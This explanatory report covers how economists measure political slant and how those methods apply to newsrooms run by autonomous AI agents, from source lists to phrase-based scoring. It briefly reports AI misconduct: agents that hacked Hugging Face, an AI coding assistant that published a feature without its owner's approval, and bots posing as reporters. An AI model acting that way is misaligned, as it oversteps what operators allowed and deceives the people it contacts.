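# Measuring editorial slant in AI agents that produce news autonomously

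## What AI news agents do and what economists call slant

Editorial slant is a tilt in news content toward one political side. Economists have measured it in newspapers and television since the early 2000s, mostly by turning text into numbers and comparing them across outlets. Agent newsrooms, a newer kind of outlet, raise the question of whether those methods still work. In these newsrooms, AI agents carry out most of the steps from finding a story to publishing it. A person or company, called the operator, sets up the agents, writes their rules and is responsible for what they publish. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026), a report for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, puts the number of such outlets at about 30 worldwide, using a database that the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya built.

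Kahn interviewed five of the people behind these outlets, so most of the detail comes from operators describing their own working agent newsrooms. She did not independently audit the outlets' accuracy, as Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, a summary that an AI drafted and Abu-Fadel edited. The operators' accounts describe procedures and contain no measurements of slant.

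### One story, step by step

RuntimeWire is a US outlet covering startups and AI. Ryan Merket, a technologist, launched it in May 2026 and runs it alone. That August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI gave new details of an incident in which its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Merket, who was not in the room, spotted the disclosure in a live transcript, judged it newsworthy and fed the transcript to his agents, which cross-referenced the speakers, official materials and existing records of the incident. The first version of the story was online about six minutes later, three hours ahead of *Wired*.

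A security breach is not a very partisan topic, but the same system could produce a story about a minimum-wage vote, and slant could enter at every step.

AI news agents start by monitoring sources. *How I Built RuntimeWire* (Merket, 2026) describes a small program that runs every 30 seconds and checks which news feeds, web pages, lists of X accounts and Threads posts are due for a visit. When it finds a post on X, it fetches the author's whole thread, up to about 50 posts. The operator's list of sources therefore limits what the agents can find before any language model is involved. A list with many venture investors will probably produce more complaints about regulation than one with many union organizers. Moj Kraj, a Croatian outlet covering more than 124 localities, draws on over 2,000 sources, and with a list that long, even the operator may not know which way it leans.

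Some agents take most of their material from other people's journalism. The Dissent, which BlackRock portfolio specialist Dakota Carrasco runs in his spare time, covers San Francisco, New York and Chicago. Its agents search news articles and forums such as Reddit. The San Francisco news site Mission Local found that the coverage relies heavily on human reporters' work, including Mission Local's own. An agent that rewrites a local newspaper's stories can reproduce the paper's slant along with its facts.

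The next step is choosing a story. Merket chose the Black Hat story himself, but ordinarily a small, fast model (OpenAI's gpt-5-mini in the setup he described in May) reviews up to 25 candidates at a time under his instructions, and anything older than about 48 hours is dropped. Most stories are rejected at this step. According to figures Merket sent to Ingram, reported in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, RuntimeWire published 1,627 articles in 11 weeks out of 71,796 stories, or 2.3 percent.

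When a filter is that selective, a slight preference has a large effect on what gets published. Suppose equal numbers of candidate stories favor each of two parties, and the model passes 3 percent of those favoring the first and 2 percent of those favoring the second. Nobody looking at single decisions would notice the one-point difference. Yet 60 percent of the published stories would favor the first party, even though each story could be fair on its own.

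At Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, no human takes part in choosing stories. Each morning, two agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models gather news independently, and automated checks filter what they find. The system then selects and writes stories under a public charter, the operator's written editorial rules. Emilio Salmeri, the operator, used the charter to ban all crime and court reporting. He told Kahn that the strictest rules apply where his own responsibility is greatest, so the motive looks like caution. Still, parties of the right often campaign hardest on crime, and a site that never covers it will differ from a newspaper that covers it daily. Whether that difference counts as slant depends on what the site is compared with.

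An agent's choice of sources determines whose account the reader gets. RuntimeWire's agents went to the speakers and to official materials, which is sensible for a security disclosure but would be lopsided for coverage of a strike. The Wire by Acutus, an AI-generated news site, is a cruder case. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston describes an email that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode received from "Michael Chen", a bot posing as a reporter. The email sought comment for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee but already gave the article's full title, and Johnston calls the framing highly loaded.

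Then a model writes the article. Habits the model acquired in training can influence the wording, as can anything the operator has added. Carrasco gave each of The Dissent's agents a name and a persona. The tech reporter is "skeptical of hype", which is fairly harmless. Ingram quotes a description of the sports writer that includes the phrase "no right-coded grift". If those words are part of the model's instructions, they give it a political cue when it writes about sports.

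Automated checks follow, and they mostly test claims against sources rather than look for slant. Redazione Zero runs separate AI verifiers that fact-check each article and can block it. Merket says RuntimeWire holds a story when the evidence is thin or nobody can attribute a central fact. An article can pass checks like these if every sentence is true, even if all its sources come from one camp. Tihomir Jauk, the developer of Moj Kraj, comes closer to checking for slant. He scores drafts on several factors, including neutrality, and only 20 to 30 of roughly 100 daily drafts clear the threshold. The quality of such a score depends on the scorer's idea of neutrality. If the same model writes and checks the draft, the check may not flag phrases that the model was likely to write.

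Publishing also involves choices. Merket's system can turn stories into videos and podcast episodes, post them on X and email a recap to subscribers. Choosing which stories get this treatment is a second round of selection, which a researcher will miss by counting each article on the website once. At Redazione Zero, a final AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. Readers can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours, and Salmeri himself decides on corrections and withdrawals. By October 2026, the site had published four corrections, one of them over a misread fact-check.

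### How much a human sees first

The share of articles that a human reviews before publication ranges from none to all. The table follows Kahn and Abu-Fadel, except for Daily News, a US company that Columbia Journalism Review profiled in *Automating Local News* in December 2026. The company's founder, Paul Allen, lets people start a paper for their town and fill it with AI-generated articles based on public meeting transcripts and government documents.

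| Outlet | Place | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Redazione Zero | Italy | No human review; AI verifiers can block an article |
| RuntimeWire | United States | Merket sets the conditions for automatic publication and steps in on some stories |
| Moj Kraj | Croatia | Drafts must clear a score threshold |
| Tucson Daily Brief | Arizona | None for routine aggregation; the founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every town hall draft |
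| Journal Métro | Montreal | The editor-in-chief, Olivier Robichaud, verifies every draft |
| Daily News | 45 local papers, US | 34 have a human editor, who may do as much or as little as they like; 11 have no local editor |

Operators' descriptions of their own review should be read carefully. In an email to journalists quoted by Ingram, Merket described "a human editor making the final call." He also described to Kahn deciding in advance what the system may publish automatically. These descriptions can both be accurate if they apply to different stories. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* reports that a human carried out one of five review steps at Acutus, and that the median time for the whole review was 44 seconds.

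The amount of human review matters for measurement because an edited article can carry slant from both the AI and the editor. De Leon says his town hall drafts arrive about 90 percent ready. Any slant in the finished piece may come from the draft or from his changes, and a researcher cannot tell which from the published text alone. Omar Billawala, who runs three Daily News papers in the San Francisco Bay Area, said of his own role, "Your own bias creeps in." Futurism describes a field in Acutus's feed that holds the AI's original wording next to a suggested edit. With records like that, a researcher could score both versions and attribute the difference to the editing. Redazione Zero largely avoids the problem because no person touches the text before readers see it, though Salmeri's charter still shapes it.

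### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, which may be a piece of a word). It writes by drawing one, adding it to the text and starting again. The probability it gives to a whole text of words $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is therefore a product:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

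A model's slanted wording comes from these conditional probabilities. After "the senator wants to tax", one model might continue more often with "the estates of the wealthy" and another with "family farms". Either phrase can appear in any single article, so the difference shows in how often each model uses them.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text from the web, books and other sources, and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the words that actually came next. The model learns grammar and facts this way, and also political vocabulary, roughly in proportion to how much of each kind the training text contains. After pretraining alone, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions.

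Post-training, the later stage, shapes how the model answers. Developers first train the model on examples of good responses. People or other models then rate its attempts, and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Raters who find one side's phrasing slightly more reasonable can shift the model toward it without anyone intending to teach it politics. Most operators do neither stage themselves. They rent a finished model, called the underlying model, from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and they control the charter, the list of sources and the surrounding software.

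That software turns the model into an agent. It gives the model a task, the operator's rules and a set of tools, such as a web search, a page reader and a publishing system. The model produces a request, such as a search query, and the software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. This process repeats until the model produces an article or stops without one.

Someone who asks a chatbot for 500 words on a budget vote has already chosen the topic. If they also paste in the documents, they have chosen the sources, and wording is most of what the model can still vary. An agent's output also depends on which query it ran, which pages it opened and when it stopped looking. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about the writing step from articles written on request, but little about the steps before it. Some of an agent's decisions leave no article behind, so a measure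 built on published text cannot register them. The Dissent, for example, lets readers follow its agents run by run, and Mission Local noticed runs that ended with an agent finding nothing worth a story.

### Slant as economists use the word

There are far more facts than any outlet can print, so each outlet chooses which to report and how to word them, and readers form beliefs from the result. Two outlets can print nothing false and still leave their readers with different beliefs about the same government. Economists call this difference slant when it runs along political lines. A slant score places an outlet to the left or right of a stated comparison, such as another newspaper or a party's speeches, and the scale has no known neutral point.

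Slant is separate from factual error. An article can get a vote count wrong without leaning either way, and an accurate article can lean heavily. Readers therefore can't infer Redazione Zero's politics from its four corrections, and couldn't if it had issued none. Slant and error overlap when an outlet's mistakes keep favoring the same side, but a checker who looks for mistakes one at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern.

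Suppose a city council votes 5 to 4 to move 3 percent of the police budget to homeless shelters. One outlet writes that the council "cut police funding" and another that it "funded new shelter beds". Both are true, and the difference is slant in wording. If the two outlets used the same wording, but one quoted the police union and a shop owner while the other quoted a shelter director and a criminologist, the slant would be in the choice of sources. A third outlet skips the vote and leads with a burglary, and a fourth leads with a death from exposure. Any slant here is in the choice of stories, and reading either article would not reveal it.

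Acutus, an AI-written outlet, shows the last form in practice. James, in *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, relays Johnston's observation that the site had no coherent editorial identity and that its mix of stories resembled a public relations firm's client list. It ran articles favorable to the pharmaceutical industry, the cryptocurrency lobby and several Republican Senate campaigns alongside articles supporting the AI industry's policies. Johnston reports that a super PAC (an American campaign fund that may raise unlimited money) linked to OpenAI appears to be paying for the site. He examined the site and its connections but had no comparison group, so his evidence supports a suspicion about who set the slant better than an estimate of its size.

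Economists classify slant by its source. Supply-driven slant comes from owners, journalists or, for agents, the training of the underlying model. Demand-driven slant arises when an outlet caters to its audience's preferences. If the suspicion about Acutus is right, its slant is supply-driven and comes from the operator rather than the model's training.

### One model behind many outlets

Slant has traditionally been specific to each newspaper. Agent newsrooms weaken this link because unrelated outlets can run on the same underlying model. OpenAI's models have sorted startup news for RuntimeWire in the United States and gathered general news for Redazione Zero in Italy. All 45 Daily News papers use one company's AI tools, and Allen expects to cover thousands of communities within months. Even a long list of bylines can mislead, since the 24 AI agents introduced in Sicilia Today's *La redazione*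 have their own names and specialties, from regional politics to the mafia, but all work under one charter.

A little arithmetic shows what sharing does. Write the slant of outlet $i$ as

$$s_i = m + e_i,$$

where $m$ is the part that comes from the shared model and $e_i$ the part that comes from that outlet's own sources, charter and editors. Suppose the $e_i$ are independent of one another, average zero and have standard deviation $\sigma$. Across $n$ outlets the average slant is $m$ plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For 45 outlets the local part shrinks to about 15 percent of its size in a single outlet, because editors who lean left offset editors who lean right. The shared part does not shrink at all. In practice $m$ will not be perfectly constant, since a charter can strengthen or mute a model's habits, but any common component behaves this way.

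Daily News uses AI to score each article after publication for political leaning, newsworthiness and sources cited. The company does this to counter its editors' biases and mistakes, which are part of $e_i$. If the scoring model has the same tendencies as the writing model, the scores could fail to reflect $m$ at all. A reader who compares two towns' papers would also miss $m$, because it is present in both. Finding it requires counting words, sources and stories over many articles and comparing the totals with those from news that the model did not produce.

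## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

A researcher studying an agent newsroom can measure the underlying model, the whole agent system or the published stream. Measuring the model means prompting it directly with questions or writing tasks. Measuring the system means running the model with its charter, source list, tools and automated checks, on inputs the researcher chooses. The published stream is everything readers could see over some period, including any changes a human editor made.

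Measurements of the model, the system and the published stream can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a model's wording favors the left, and a charter tells it to quote a business group in every story about regulation. The model alone would test left, and the system might test near the middle. An editor who likes business stories could then push the published stream to the right. Anyone who wants to know what RuntimeWire's readers get needs to measure the published stream. An operator who is rewriting a charter needs to measure the system, since the charter has no effect on the model alone. Someone worried that 45 local papers share one company's AI would naturally start with the model.

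Most existing measurements are of models, which are easy to access and cheap to test. The measurements below come from chatbots answering questions, texts written on request and browser tools that summarize news, and none comes from a working newsroom run by AI agents.

### Political questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz with 62 propositions. The respondent agrees or disagrees with each, and the site converts the answers into a position on an economic axis (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). Researchers have given it to many language models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that its baseline model landed firmly in the left-libertarian quadrant, in line with earlier results for GPT models.

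The quiz is unreliable. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that it exaggerates the bias of some popular models, including a version of GPT-3.5, and that forcing a model to pick from fixed answers shifts the result far more than changing how the question is introduced. The paper recommends using items from established surveys, open-ended answers and several phrasings of each prompt. A score near the center is also hard to interpret, because it may not reflect centrist views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) proposes that the smallest models often score there because their answers barely depend on the content of the propositions.

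Even a reliable questionnaire would measure which opinions a model endorses when asked, whereas a news agent's job is to describe events such as a council vote. A model's questionnaire answers can differ politically from its free-text answers, even when neither is news. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using both multiple-choice questions and free text. For the seven models with downloadable weights, the two kinds of answer correlated at only 0.58 and fell on the same political side in 70.6 percent of matched cases. A correlation of 0.58 means one score accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. A news article is less like a multiple-choice answer than a free-text answer is, so its slant probably correlates even more weakly with questionnaire scores.

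In the same experiment, the researchers swapped contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", while keeping the policy question the same. This reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent for three closed ones. The problem matters more for agents because they get much of their vocabulary from the pages they read. If models react to a source's wording as they do to a user's (which the experiment did not test), an agent could lean one way on a police union's press release and the other way on a civil liberties group's, and a single questionnaire score would not describe its slant.

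Asking models for whole texts is closer to journalism. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) had seven small open models write a Democratic and a Republican article on each of 1,000 political topics. Each model then chose between its own two articles without being told which was which. Phi-4 chose the Democratic one 76 percent of the time, while Cohere's model did so 52 percent of the time, close to an even split. But the prompts asked for partisan articles, so the experiment measured which of two slanted texts a model chose, and it could have chosen the better-written one.

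*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) measured bias without classifying it as left or right. Six models were given neutrally phrased prompts asking for help writing about 107 issues from the Swedish election campaign. Most of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the issues, whereas most of Grok's supported the proposition on 50. No model mostly opposed the proposition on any issue. "Support" means agreement with the proposition as worded, and some propositions came from the left and others from the right. A model that agreed with all of them would therefore look biased on this count without having consistent politics.

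### The developers' own tests

AI companies have moved away from questionnaires too. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, on five kinds of bias:

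- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI's older models showed the most bias, scoring up to 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Neutral questions produced little bias and charged questions a moderate amount, with charged liberal questions having the largest effect.

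Only one of the five kinds, one-sided coverage, carries over easily to news. Dismissing a user or amplifying a user's slant requires a user with a view, whereas a news agent mostly works from a feed. OpenAI also left web search out of the test because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection, but a large part of any slant in an agent newsroom could arise in those steps.

OpenAI estimates that under 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that rate is based on all responses, including recipes and homework help. If one response in 100 were political, the rate among political responses could be as high as 1 percent. The rate among political responses would be the relevant one for an outlet that covers only politics, but only if its agents worked under conditions like ChatGPT's.

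Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair come from opposite sides, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. A grading model checks whether both get help of similar depth and quality (even-handedness), whether the answers acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refuses. A model's rank depends on which of these properties is measured. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's two models 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Yet Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views in 31 percent of its responses, close to Grok 4's 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 35.

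Measured even-handedness also depends somewhat on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading and agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of even-handedness judgments. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but did not do what was asked.

Later Claude models have scored about as well or better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that even-handedness rose from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5 to 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, while refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories arguing a position and requests to persuade the user.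 Newsrooms have little use for either, so an operator who upgraded from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 has no reason to expect a 3.4-point improvement in its news coverage.

The Mythos figures are for the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Anthropic's consumer app adds instructions on political neutrality. An agent newsroom normally uses the model through a programming interface and writes its own instructions, and Anthropic says such customers may configure Claude to reflect their own values. The newsroom's charter can therefore override the behavior the test measured.

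A more basic problem is that paired requests test whether a model serves both sides equally well when both ask, while an agent newsroom chooses stories without such requests. A model could write equally good essays for and against a tax cut, score 100 percent on the test, and still pass over every story in which the tax cut worked. The developers' tests are useful for choosing a model and for noticing when an update has changed its political behavior, but measuring the slant of published news requires examining the news itself.

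### Four yardsticks

Every slant score measures distance from a reference point. For example, articles from an outlet run by AI agents might average +0.10 on a scale from −1 (sounds Democratic) to +1 (sounds Republican), where zero is the midpoint between the two parties' speeches in Congress. If human newspapers covering the same events average +0.20 and the documents the agents read average +0.10, the outlet leans right of the congressional midpoint, left of the newspapers, and neither way relative to its sources. A headline that reported only one of these comparisons would be misleading.

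Speeches in Congress are convenient reference texts for measuring slant because the speakers' parties are public record. Researchers can build a scale from the phrases each party favors, or train a program on news articles that politicians chose to tweet, as in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026). They can then place many outlets on one scale and track them for years. But the scale's midpoint depends on how the two parties talk, so when one party's language shifts, an outlet's score changes even if its coverage has not. In countries with several parties, such as Italy or Croatia, a scale between two of them may not describe the politics at all.

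Comparing news with politicians' speech also captures some kinds of partisanship poorly. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) found that MSNBC and CNN spent more effort criticizing Republican positions than affirming Democratic ones, while Fox News mostly reinforced Republican views. If an outlet attacks one party without using the other's phrases, the comparison could understate its slant. The same study rated Fox as more conservative than MSNBC is liberal, and five different language models gave the same result. That consistency makes the ratings more credible, but they still measure each network's distance from a center that someone had to choose.

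Comparing an agent's articles with human outlets' coverage of the same events removes a major confounder. If an agent covers more strikes than a newspaper does, its overall vocabulary will differ even if both describe strikes the same way. Comparing only articles about the same strike avoids this problem, and studies that pair human and generated articles rely on this kind of matching. However, matching excludes stories that only one outlet ran, so it misses slant in story selection. Agents that rewrite other people's reporting, as The Dissent's largely do, will also look close to the human outlets because they copied from them.

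A group of outlets balanced between left and right does not necessarily supply a neutral point of comparison. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 articles from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning American outlets. A language model labeled 4,203 of the articles as negative toward Republicans and 2,136 as negative toward Democrats. Republicans may have given reporters more to criticize in those months, or the outlets or the labels may be slanted. Either way, an agent that matched this group exactly would reproduce the imbalance and still receive a slant score of zero.

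Comparing an agent's articles with their source material isolates what the agent added or removed. Xia and colleagues made this comparison for 41,331 article summaries produced by three AI browsers. On average, 28.3 percent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 percent of right-leaning ones became less slanted when summarized, and 94.7 percent of neutral ones stayed neutral. Microsoft Edge toned down 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones, whereas Chrome and Perplexity's Comet treated the two sides about equally.

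The results for stance toward Republicans seem to slant in opposite directions depending on whether one compares rates or numbers of articles. The browsers neutralized 41.2 percent of the 835 pro-Republican articles but only 22.6 percent of the 4,203 anti-Republican ones, which looks like a tilt against Republicans. But those rates amount to roughly 340 pro-Republican and 950 anti-Republican articles, so a reader of the whole set would lose far more criticism of Republicans than praise. The researchers add that the gap in rates may only reflect how the original articles express praise and criticism. If praise tends to sit in a few adjectives and criticism in reported events, any summary will lose the praise first.

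Comparing an agent's output with its sources requires a record of what the agent read. A browser summary supplies this record automatically, but an agent newsroom may not keep one. The comparison also doesn't detect slant that comes from the choice of sources. If an agent faithfully summarizes ten press releases from one party, the published page will be very slanted even though the summaries add no slant.

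**Mirrored inputs.** The researcher takes a real story, exchanges the parties and gives the agent both versions. If the agent treats the parties alike, the two articles should lean equally far in opposite directions. Write $s(x)$ for the slant score of the article about the original story $x$, and $s(x')$ for the mirrored one. The unequal treatment is

$$a = \frac{s(x) + s(x')}{2},$$

which is zero when the scores cancel. Say a Republican senator filed a financial disclosure late and the article scores −0.30. With a Democratic senator in the same position, it scores +0.10. Then $a = -0.10$: the agent was harder on the Republican for the same lapse.

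The method is attractive because it does not directly compare the agent with any human newspaper or politician. It suits late filings, budget votes and campaign donations, where either party could plausibly be in either role. It works badly for an abortion ban, because a Democratic sponsor would be surprising and a good reporter would say so. Real names are also a problem, because the model's training data includes information about the real senator. An agent with web access will look up the mirrored story and find that it never happened, so the researcher also has to supply invented search results. Even when the method works, a result of zero means only that the agent treated equal facts equally. The facts in a given month may not be equal, and the method cannot determine how much coverage each party deserved.

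Readers' judgments do not settle where neutral is either. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers. Agreement across parties is decent evidence of the direction of a slant but weaker evidence of a neutral point, because a text can satisfy both sides by leaving out whatever either would dislike. OpenAI had a similar problem, since even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

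Without a true zero, researchers can measure only differences. If two outlets score +0.10 and +0.25 on the same scale, the gap is 0.15 wherever the center lies. The same is true of one outlet's scores before and after a change of model. Claims about gaps and changes are safer than claims that an outlet "is biased", and a result that holds under two yardsticks with different weaknesses is safer still.

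### Collecting the articles

An archive of published stories is the right material for measuring the published stream because it contains what readers could see. Researchers should save the pages as they appear, because websites change. The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026) recounts how an AI coding assistant published a Tucson Daily Brief feature on school closures without its owner's specific approval. The feature listed a school that the district had already taken off the list. The owner pulled it, and a replacement went up at the same address with no note about the earlier version. Anyone who downloaded the archive later would have missed what the software published on its own. The site labels how it makes each item. One report about a city council meeting is labeled with the model that wrote the draft and who edited it, and a food permit listing is labeled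 as made without a model. Labels like these let a researcher separate machine drafts from the rest.

Controlled reruns are a good way to answer questions about the system. The researcher gives the agent the same saved feeds, documents and search results several times, changing one thing at a time. The search results have to be saved because a live search will return different pages next week. Reruns cannot reproduce breaking news or an editor's mood, and the researcher needs the operator's cooperation or a close copy of the setup to run them.

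One run per input is too few, since models choose words partly at random. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran each of their wording and premise prompts five times. Multiple-choice answers were mostly consistent, though one model gave contradictory answers in 17 percent of cases on one set of questions. Free-text answers varied more. Anthropic warns that scores on its test may vary between runs by somewhat more than the published margins of error.

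A model's name is not enough to identify the version that ran. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that ChatGPT users were getting a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, still had the July version under the same name. A study that recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could mistake a model update for a change in an outlet's politics. Studies should therefore record the exact version, the date and the text of the charter for every article.

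Stories that never appear are harder to collect. Moj Kraj rejects most of its drafts, partly on a neutrality score, so its published articles will look more neutral than its agents' typical work. Published articles are enough to measure what readers see, but measuring the agents also requires the rejected drafts and failed runs. Output may also be missing more often for one political side than the other. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a short biography of the user along with each question, only 59 percent of prompts produced a usable rating, and the model failed more often for conservative users than for liberal ones. Averaging the usable ratings would have been misleading, and the researchers left the model out of that part of the analysis.

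### How many articles are enough

A thousand articles sounds like plenty. But articles about one event share facts, quotes and often whole phrases, so the twentieth story about a budget vote adds less information than the first. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average. With $k$ articles per event and a correlation of $\rho$ between the scores of any two articles on the same event,

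$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

In the design effect, $1 + (k-1)\rho$, the 1 is the variance an article would contribute on its own, and $(k-1)\rho$ is the variance added by its correlation with the other $k-1$ articles on the same event. For 1,000 articles, 20 on each of 50 events, and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$. The sample is therefore about as informative as $1{,}000 / 6.7 \approx 149$ independent articles.

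Treating the articles as independent can reverse a conclusion. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, this assumption gives a 95 percent margin of error of about ±0.03, when the correct margin is about ±0.08. An outlet that scored 0.05 to the right of its comparison would look clearly slanted with the smaller margin but indistinguishable from the comparison with the correct one.

Adding more articles on the same events hardly helps. With 100 articles on each of the 50 events, the sample grows to 5,000, but its effective size is only 163 independent articles and can't exceed $50/0.3 \approx 167$ however many are added. Spreading the original 1,000 articles over 200 events, five on each, lowers the design effect to 2.2 and raises the effective sample size to about 455. The same arithmetic applies to rerunning an agent on the same input. Repeats average out the randomness in its wording,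 but new events are needed to learn how it handles other news. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption here, and a real study would estimate it from a first batch of articles.

Outlets that share a model also form a cluster, so another hundred Daily News towns would add little more than one observation as evidence for a claim about AI newsrooms in general.

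## Scoring an agent's wording against partisan speech

One of the oldest ways to score slant from wording is to compare an outlet's language with that of each party's politicians. The method needs no AI judge, and anyone can inspect the list of phrases behind a result. Economists designed it for newspapers, and most of the evidence for it comes from newspapers, television and Congress. Researchers have since applied it to text that language models wrote on request and to Reddit comments, some probably written with AI help. None of the studies below scored a working newsroom run by AI agents.

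### From speeches to a list of phrases

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) built the standard version of this method and scored 433 American daily newspapers to compare the influence of readers and owners on slant. The reference texts came from the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of House and Senate debates. A program identified the speaker of each passage, dropped very common words such as "to" and "the", and reduced the rest to their roots, so "war on terror", "war against terror" and "wars on terror" all became "war terror". The program then counted how often each member of Congress used every two-word and three-word phrase.

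This produces millions of phrases, most of them useless for scoring a newspaper. For example, members of Congress often say "yield the remainder of my time", but the phrase almost never appears in news stories. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore kept only two-word phrases that appeared in 200 to 15,000 newspaper headlines between 2000 and 2005, and three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 1,000. They call these cutoffs arbitrary, but their results held up under stricter ones.

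They ranked the remaining phrases by how unevenly the parties used them. For a phrase $p$, let $f_{pR}$ and $f_{pD}$ be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used it, and let $f_{\sim pR}$ and $f_{\sim pD}$ be their uses of all other phrases of the same length. The ranking statistic is Pearson's chi-squared:

$$\chi^2_p=\frac{(f_{pR}\,f_{\sim pD}-f_{pD}\,f_{\sim pR})^2}{(f_{pR}+f_{pD})(f_{pR}+f_{\sim pR})(f_{pD}+f_{\sim pD})(f_{\sim pR}+f_{\sim pD})}$$

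(The textbook version multiplies this by the total number of phrases spoken. That total is the same for every phrase of a given length, so it does not affect the ranking.)

Chi-squared is harder to compute than a simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses, but it takes the amount of evidence into account. A phrase that one Republican used once and no Democrat ever used has an infinite ratio, while "death tax", which Republicans said 365 times and Democrats 35, has a ratio of only about 10. If the two parties spoke equally much, the textbook value of chi-squared for a rare phrase is close to $(f_{pR}-f_{pD})^2/(f_{pR}+f_{pD})$, which gives 1 for the phrase used once and 272 for "death tax". Gentzkow and Shapiro took the top 500 phrases of each length, 1,000 in all.

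Many of these phrases match what is known about party strategy. In 2005 the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised candidates to describe a proposed change to Social Security as creating "personal" rather than "private" accounts. "Personal accounts" was one of the most Republican phrases, and "private accounts" was one of the most Democratic. Other phrases have little to do with persuasion, such as "credit card" and "Rosa Parks" on the Democratic side and "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry" on the Republican side. A Nashville newspaper would score as slightly more Republican for covering the Grand Ole Opry, which is a local concert hall.

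### From phrases to a score

The next step links each phrase to ideology. For each member of Congress $c$, Gentzkow and Shapiro used the share of the two-party vote that George W. Bush won in the member's district or state in 2004, written $y_c$. They also computed $\tilde f_{pc}$, the share of the member's uses of the 1,000 phrases that went to phrase $p$. Then they fitted a straight line for each phrase:

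$$\tilde f_{pc}\approx a_p+b_p\,y_c$$

The slope $b_p$ is positive if members from more Republican places use the phrase more, negative if they use it less, and near zero if use of the phrase has little relation to ideology.

For a newspaper $n$, the phrase shares $\tilde f_{pn}$ are known but the ideology is not. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore ran the calculation backward, looking for the value of $y$ at which the 1,000 lines together come closest to the newspaper's actual phrase shares. Minimizing the sum of squared misses, $\sum_p(\tilde f_{pn}-a_p-b_p\,y)^2$, gives

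$$\hat y_n=\frac{\sum_{p=1}^{1000} b_p\,(\tilde f_{pn}-a_p)}{\sum_{p=1}^{1000} b_p^2}$$

The numerator rises when the newspaper uses Republican phrases more often and falls when it uses Democratic phrases more often. Phrases with steeper slopes have more weight. The denominator converts the result to the scale of vote shares, so $\hat y_n$ estimates how Republican a district would be if its member of Congress talked like the newspaper.

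The estimate is right on average only if the other influences on a newspaper's choice of phrases, including house style and local subject matter, are unrelated to the slopes. If a newspaper's house style happens to favor phrases with negative slopes, the formula will count that preference as liberal ideology.

### How noisy the score is

Gentzkow and Shapiro first tried the formula on members of Congress, whose ideology they already knew. The correlation between estimated and actual ideology was 0.61, so ideology accounted for 37 percent (0.61 squared) of the variation in scores. If newspapers' scores are equally noisy, 63 percent of their variation is noise.

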